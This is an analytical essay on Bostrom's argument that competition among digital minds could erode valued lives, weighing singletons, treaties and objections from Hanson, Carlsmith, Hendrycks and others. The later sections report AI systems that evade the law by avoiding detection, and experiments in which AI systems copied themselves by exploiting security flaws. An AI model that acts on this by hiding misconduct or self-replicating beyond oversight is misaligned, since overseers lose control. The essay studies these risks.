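*Superintelligence* describes three ways in which a world of many powers could become a singleton after advanced AI arrives. One is a second technological leap. Competing emulations might, for instance, develop far more capable AI, and whoever developed it first could gain a decisive lead. The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. According to Assadi, it took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country that starts at 15% to perhaps 95%. But if several countries accelerated together, the balance between them might hardly change.

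Another way is for one organisation to outgrow all the rest. Human organisations waste a lot of effort on conflicts of interest, because employees have their own aims and need to be watched. Copies of a single mind could share one aim. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, argued that selection would favour groups of related programs that act as "software superorganisms", much like colonies of social insects. A member would accept its own deletion if that helped the group, since the other copies would still pursue the group's goal. Such a group would need fewer guards and could grow larger before internal inefficiency limited its growth. Beren Millidge (2026) makes a similar case for AI systems in general, arguing that human organisations don't grow into a single "supermind" because communication and coordination take too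 much time and effort.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson read Shulman's paper as supporting the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Shared goals alone would not be enough to achieve this because, as Assadi notes, a group whose members all want the same thing can still have trouble sharing information and overseeing its work.

Either of these routes could produce a singleton without saving anything that Bostrom values. The winner would have gained its position through competition, which may by then have changed what it wants. For example, a superorganism whose members had lost all interest in play would have little reason to subsidise it. Assadi argues more generally that if selection has already altered people's values, a later chance to choose the future comes too late to restore the original ones.

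The remaining route, a treaty, could come early enough to avoid this. Its parties would save the resources that wars and arms races would use up, and could settle space without wastefully racing to claim it. But they would have to monitor one another, enforce the terms and agree on how to divide the gains.

Enforcement is difficult because a treaty can change the balance of power. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of whatever is in dispute. But the extra resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands. The parties could deposit large sums that they forfeit if they cheat, or jointly build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce the agreement, an idea Assadi credits to Bostrom and Shulman.

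Joint construction has its own risk. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write code that would seem to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads honestly while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program looked innocent but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may reveal as little about their intentions as a brain scan does about ours.

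Bargaining can fail even when monitoring and enforcement work perfectly. In Chapter 11, Bostrom considers an agent that commits itself to accepting no less than 99% of the gains from an agreement. If the commitment is visible and irreversible, the other party does better to take 1% than to get nothing. Every party therefore has a reason to make such a commitment first. If two of them do so at once, their demands add up to 198% and no agreement is possible, even though both would have gained from one. A greater ability to make binding promises helps with enforcement but makes this problem worse.

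### Is a singleton the only remedy?

Bostrom writes that only a singleton could control evolution. He considers how eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning for it. In a general war over resources, alliances would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the victors could never turn on them. But a permanent, unchallenged alliance that enforces its own rules is itself a singleton, and war is a destructive and dangerous way to create one.

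Assadi has a better test, under which a future is "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He suggests farming as a precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they won the fights over territory. He says that a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could stop such a process.

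Coordination without a ruler exists on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones, and they policed the scheme themselves. Among states, the campaign against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer also succeeded without a world government. Such cases pose little challenge to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would work, because he defines the term broadly. Coordination that covered the whole world, lasted indefinitely and could defeat any challenger would be a singleton of the loose kind, like the moral code. If it fell short of that, one successful defector could restart the competition.

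A strong defensive advantage is an exception. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. A community that could hold its territory against a far richer attacker could tolerate a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Assadi mentions that the physics of space may eventually favour defence, since in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. Each community would still have to control selection inside its own borders, and could protect only what it had claimed. Defence could therefore save eudaemonic life without recovering the opportunities that Bostrom also wants to save.

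Assadi argues that the probability of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover, is at least the probability that all three of his conditions fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of holding, given that the others have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at at least 12.5%. Bringing this bound below 1% with equal confidence in each condition would require nearly 80% confidence. The bound does not apply to Bostrom's bad outcome, because a future that nobody chose might still be good.

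### The fear of permanent tyranny

Bostrom grants that if a singleton goes wrong, all of civilisation goes wrong with it, and that the usual correctives would be missing. When one country adopts a ruinous system today, others may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and successful neighbours give reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. He suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies as a safeguard, but this would not help if those in charge were bad from the start.

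Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global totalitarian state would be more stable than any earlier one because its rulers, having no rivals, could forbid change. Rulers with rivals have to keep up with new technology and ideas, even though these may undermine them. Hanson's less sinister worry is that a world government would slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems do, with no competitor to replace it.

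How a singleton forms may determine who controls it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a world government. If a private company built it, the AGI might obey the chief executive, who could then ignore the board and shareholders and become a dictator in practice. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers a government-led project. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues against having a singleton. It describes civilisation as a superintelligence already aligned with human interests, and argues that the effort of building a well-meaning singleton could instead go towards a world of many players. But civilisation has served human interests while it depended on human work, and Bostrom's argument concerns a future in which it no longer depends on that work.

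Both dangers could be permanent, so it matters how quickly competition would do its damage. If eudaemonic agents would take centuries to lose their position, people have time to look for remedies short of a singleton and to wait for better institutions, but waiting is risky if those agents would lose it within a few years of the arrival of copyable minds. Bostrom did not claim to know how quickly this would happen. He ended the 2004 paper by saying that even if only a singleton could prevent the catastrophe, it is a separate question which policies to promote now, because a singleton could also make oppression global and permanent.

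### Bostrom's later proposals

In his later work, Bostrom still worries about competition but insists less on a single global decision-maker. He and his colleagues warn in the 2018 version of their paper on AI policy that evolutionary dynamics might have bad effects that are "impossible to avoid without effective global coordination". They recommend improving existing institutions and studying world government. They also suggest that it may be better to develop AI in a way that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically.

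*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about sudden destruction rather than slow selection. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that would destroy civilisation by default, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. He argues that to be generally able to survive such inventions, the world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He considers this a reason to have them, but one that their dangers might outweigh.

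In 2025 Bostrom proposed a much more modest plan, open global investment. Private companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, with strong corporate governance, and investors around the world could buy shares in them. This would spread the profits and might make countries less anxious about losing the race. But it would leave rival companies and states in place, so it could not by itself stop the selection he described in 2004. The plan is for managing the arrival of AGI, and he could support it while still thinking that a singleton will be needed later. The 2018 wording, "effective global coordination", is the better guide to his long-run view. He still thinks that competition may need a global remedy, but this could include agreements between states that remain independent.

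## Objections that good values need not lose

A global agreement to restrain competition is worth its dangers only if competition would do the damage Bostrom fears. Some writers think good values can survive competition, and others think natural selection is a poor guide to how digital minds will develop. Hanson shares many of Bostrom's expectations but doubts that the result would be a disaster.

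### Disowning our descendants

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compares people who reject a future of poor, hard-working emulations with parents who disown a child. Parents might cut off a son who refuses to fight for his country, and realise too late that their patriotism was only an opinion they had adopted to support a deeper value. Foragers often despised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers despised industrial life, so he argues that we should expect to dislike whatever comes after us. He advises us, as he does again in *The Age of Em* (2016), to find out what typical emulations would enjoy and take pride in, and what they would criticise about us, before deciding to oppose them. He accepts that someone who still objects after doing this may be right.

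In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, he also points out that universal abundance requires strict limits on population, so it benefits those who already exist at the expense of those who never will. Suppose some hardware can run either a million emulations in luxury or a billion at subsistence, and a subsistence life is a hundredth as good as a luxurious one. The billion would still have ten times as much total welfare. This argument will persuade people who think that creating a good life benefits the one who lives it, but not those who think we owe nothing to people who never exist.

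Bostrom can concede most of this objection, since he thinks emulations might be happy. His best reply is that emulations might not last. Foragers, farmers and office workers were all conscious and had friends and jokes, but if competition goes on to replace emulations with minds that feel nothing, no one will be left with a point of view to study. Contentment would also be weak evidence that emulations' lives were good if employers could select or edit workers to be content.

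Hanson could answer that evolution selected our tastes too, so we have no grounds to distrust theirs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to this kind of argument in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast conversation with Fin Moorhouse. He imagines a small fish that gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which could then give rise to a big fish that would eat the middle one. The middle fish can be glad the process produced it and still want the process to stop there.

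Hanson and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about the factual question of whether minds shaped by long competition would remain conscious and content. If they would, the remaining dispute is whether a life of almost constant work is good when the worker wholeheartedly approves of it.

### Saving now and spending later

The main reason for thinking that good values can compete is AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy and so keep their share of resources. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another wants to fill it with paperclips. Both can build the same factories and weapons, and they need to act differently only when they start using the resources they have secured. If the first group begins with 30% of the world's wealth, it should end with roughly 30%.

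On this view, competition selects for patience, whatever people are being patient for. A country that would fall behind by spending part of its income on art could keep up by investing all of it and postponing the art. People who care about the distant future have good reason to do this. The drudgery Bostrom describes might then be a long period of saving that people go through before they enjoy what they saved for.

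Bostrom partly anticipated this in *Superintelligence*, where he discusses "misers" who accumulate wealth by consuming very little. A miser who is saving for a festival in the far future competes just as well as one who simply likes to save. But the festival has to happen eventually, and as long as rivals can take wealth from whoever falls behind, the first group to celebrate will lose wealth to the others. Patient agents therefore need competition to end at some point, or their property to become secure. Bostrom doubts that property would be secure, and he expects values to drift in the meantime.

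Carlsmith separates the labour that earns resources from the values that direct it. Highly competitive AI systems could work for people who care about joy and beauty without sharing those values, or having any. Even if the most efficient workers turned out to be unconscious, their owners could spend the proceeds on conscious lives elsewhere. This weakens the inference from an unconscious workforce to a world without conscious life, provided that owners with such values stay in control.

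### Locust-like values

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may fail because the most competitive strategy may conflict with some agents' values more than others'. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one willing to do so. If the most efficient political system depends on exploiting its workers, anyone who cares about those workers must either accept a weaker position or cause the suffering they want to prevent. Good values may also require an agent to protect fragile human bodies, which a rival could leave unprotected.

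His main example is what he calls locust-like values, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. If settlers reaching a new galaxy could burn most of it to travel 1% faster to the next, they would arrive about 20,000 years earlier on a journey of two million years. Agents that want to use the galaxy for something, even for paperclips, would hate to burn it, but agents with locust-like values would lose nothing they care about.

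This differs from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would rather have fewer weapons and would gain from a treaty. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations could negotiate their way out of such traps. But locusts don't see the waste as a loss, so a treaty to prevent it offers them little. They also sacrifice less by threatening destructive conflict, since they don't mind devoting everything to weapons. The other side must either copy a strategy that destroys what it hoped to save or accept a smaller share.

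Real locusts would do badly in this competition because they are short-sighted and can't build spaceships. Carlsmith expects the winners to be extremely intelligent, with a deep understanding of the universe and impressive technology. He doesn't find that very reassuring, because they might still not be conscious. He also regrets the word "locust", which makes it too easy to treat a whole class of minds as pests. He would like agreements to include as many of these minds as possible.

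Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to stop locust-like values from arising or from becoming powerful enough to outgrow everyone else. This is close to Bostrom's position, but Carlsmith is disturbed by how much control it might involve. He wants civilisation to keep learning and changing in ways that nobody has approved in advance, and competition helps make this happen.

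One commenter on Carlsmith's argument thought he exaggerated the danger, because defence probably beats attack in space. Targets are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever holds a region might need only a small fraction of its resources to protect it. The commenter put the probability of this at 80%, which would mean that completely unrestrained locusts destroy about 20% of the future's expected value. These numbers are one person's estimates, and others replied that the most efficient large structures might be easy to hit.

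A defensive advantage would make the locusts' gains permanent too, and in the example of the burned galaxy the locusts arrive first. The 20% estimate therefore seems too low unless good agents can also win the race, or at least tie. Carlsmith does not claim to know how much faster settlers can travel by wasting resources, which is a question for physics and engineering.

### Can a mind keep its goals for ever?

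Competition could also stop changing values if digital minds learned to pass on their goals exactly. Human values shift partly because people die and their children disagree with them. An AI might instead design successors with exactly the same goals, and those successors would do the same. Selection would continue to improve the AIs' capabilities, but the values that existed when exact copying became possible would last indefinitely. This argument also needs the strategy-stealing assumption, because if one set of goals made its holders even slightly more competitive, those goals would still spread at the expense of the rest.

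A mind can easily copy itself unchanged, but to stay competitive it has to design better successors and check that they still share its goals. Suppose that every lineage can double each generation, and that checking reduces this growth factor by 5%, from 2 to 1.9. After 100 generations, a lineage that never checks will have about 170 times as many members as one that always does. If 1% of unchecked successors abandon the original goals in each generation, 37% of the unchecked lineage will still hold them, so it will have more members with those goals than the checked lineage. If 10% abandon them each generation, the checked lineage will have more members with the original goals, but the unchecked one will still be larger. Competition thus favors agents that are happy to have flourishing descendants of any kind.

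Bostrom doubts that values would stay fixed, because minds learn and may exchange modules. He thinks prevention would fail for the same reasons. One suggested solution is to keep a mind's goals in a separate component and improve everything around it. Engineers cannot reliably identify such a component in today's neural networks. Even with one, a mind that came to understand the world in new terms might interpret the same goal differently.

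For Bostrom, continued change in values would not be all bad, because the pressure behind it would wear down fanatical goals too, such as making paperclips forever. Early choices could also leave lasting traces, just as humans still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. But nobody could guarantee that any particular value would survive. The dispute depends on how hard it is to verify that a radically redesigned mind still has its old goals, and whether this gets easier as minds improve.

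A more philosophical hope is that very intelligent minds would discover what is truly good and pursue it. Carlsmith replies that this would not be enough, even if moral truths exist and knowing them motivates minds to act on them. If caring less about those truths gave a mind any competitive advantage, sufficiently strong selection would favour minds that cared less. He compares this to an area of mathematics in which mistaken beliefs made minds more powerful. Selection for intelligence would generally favour getting mathematics right, but selection for power could favour minds that were wrong about that area.

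### Is natural selection the right model?

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that corporations do not evolve the way organisms do, because they lack anything like DNA. A successful company can't pass on its way of working intact to its imitators. Without faithful copying, small improvements get lost before further ones can build on them.

The Price equation makes the problem precise. It is a general formula that calculates how a trait's average changes by adding the effect of some types leaving more successors to the effect of successors differing from their parents. Suppose half of all firms have a useful practice, and each of them inspires 1.2 new firms, while each of the other firms inspires one. If all the imitators copy the practice correctly, its share rises from 50% to about 55% in one generation. If a fifth of them get it wrong, its share falls to about 44%, and the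 practice eventually dies out because each firm that has it passes it on to an average of only 0.96 new firms (1.2 × 0.8).

This is a good reason to be cautious about evolutionary claims concerning firms, but it is a much weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, which is about software that can be copied almost perfectly. Even without copying errors, selection can act on the differences that already exist between minds, and designers can add more. Faithful copying also matters most for building complicated new abilities, while competition in Bostrom's scenarios mainly removes things that minds already have, such as leisure.

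#### Selfish AI and domesticated AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, since some resemblance between one generation and the next is enough. He thinks selection will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. Companies that use the second kind may outcompete the rest, so it would not be enough for only some developers to build well-behaved systems. AI generations could also be very short, leaving people little time to react.

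Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In standard biological evolution, small variations arise without foresight and pass from a few parents to their offspring. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas freely from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and they can select for docility even when they compete fiercely with other breeders. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

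In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry welcomed the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but argued that the second scenario is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but argued that it shows humans can't take control over reproduction for granted. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable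 AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), pointed out that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when a system had become evolvable enough to require such control.

Boudry and Friederich's objection damages Hendrycks's argument more than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's scenarios do not require selfish machines. Breeders might produce a docile worker that never wants a holiday, which is exactly what Bostrom fears in his drudgery scenario. Domestication would save what he values only if breeders selected for it and could still compete with others who did not.

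A mathematical model in Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) helps show why this is difficult. Each member of a lineage prepares for one of two possible environments, and only those who prepared for the right one reproduce. If the first environment occurs 70% of the time, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members prepare for it. Lo and Zhao then let agents generate variants of themselves and keep whichever an evaluator scores highest. If the scores are based on the false assumption that the environments are equally likely, the lineage settles at 50%. Its score improves along the way, and trying more variants only gets it to the wrong answer faster. By their formula, this lineage would typically be about 3,700 times smaller after 100 generations than one that had settled at 70%.

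Lo and Zhao note that natural selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages with better targets grow faster. For Bostrom, this correction is the danger. The right target in their model is whatever maximises growth, so if a breeder deliberately favoured playful minds and accepted slower growth, selection between breeders would gradually undo that choice, just as it would correct a faulty evaluator. The outcome depends on how closely humans control the reproduction of AI, and how much freedom competition leaves them to choose anything other than output.

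### What does consciousness cost?

Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on unconscious minds having some advantage over conscious ones. Carlsmith compares consciousness to a holiday. An employer gives its staff as much time off as keeps them productive, and would give none to workers who didn't need it. If consciousness similarly uses resources, competition would remove it wherever minds could be as productive without it.

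Perhaps any mind that understands the world, keeps track of itself and can reflect on its own thoughts is conscious to some degree. If so, competitors could not remove consciousness without also losing abilities they need to win. Alternatively, consciousness may depend on a particular way of organising a mind, which engineers could replace with one that does the same job with fewer resources.

Carlsmith argues that consciousness must affect the physical world, since otherwise it could not be the reason people talk about it. If it has effects, it could help or hinder a mind in competition. He also takes seriously the view that there is no deep extra fact about whether a system is conscious, much as there is none about whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive. In that case, competition might preserve some of the features we associate with consciousness and discard others, producing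 minds that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. But he finds this view hard to believe, and thinks every available theory has strange implications.

In a long enough competition, whether consciousness helps or hurts would matter more than how much. Suppose conscious and unconscious minds start out equally common and copy themselves once a day, and that consciousness reduces the growth factor by 0.1%. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, only one mind in 22,000 would be conscious. If consciousness instead raised the growth factor by 0.1%, the unconscious minds would almost disappear.

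Nobody has measured this effect or knows its direction. A direct test would compare two systems with the same abilities, one conscious and the other not, but there is no agreed way to tell which is which. Carlsmith hopes that researchers will learn to check whether an AI's statements about its own experience match what it believes. That would rule out some false reports, though an AI could still be mistaken about whether it was conscious.
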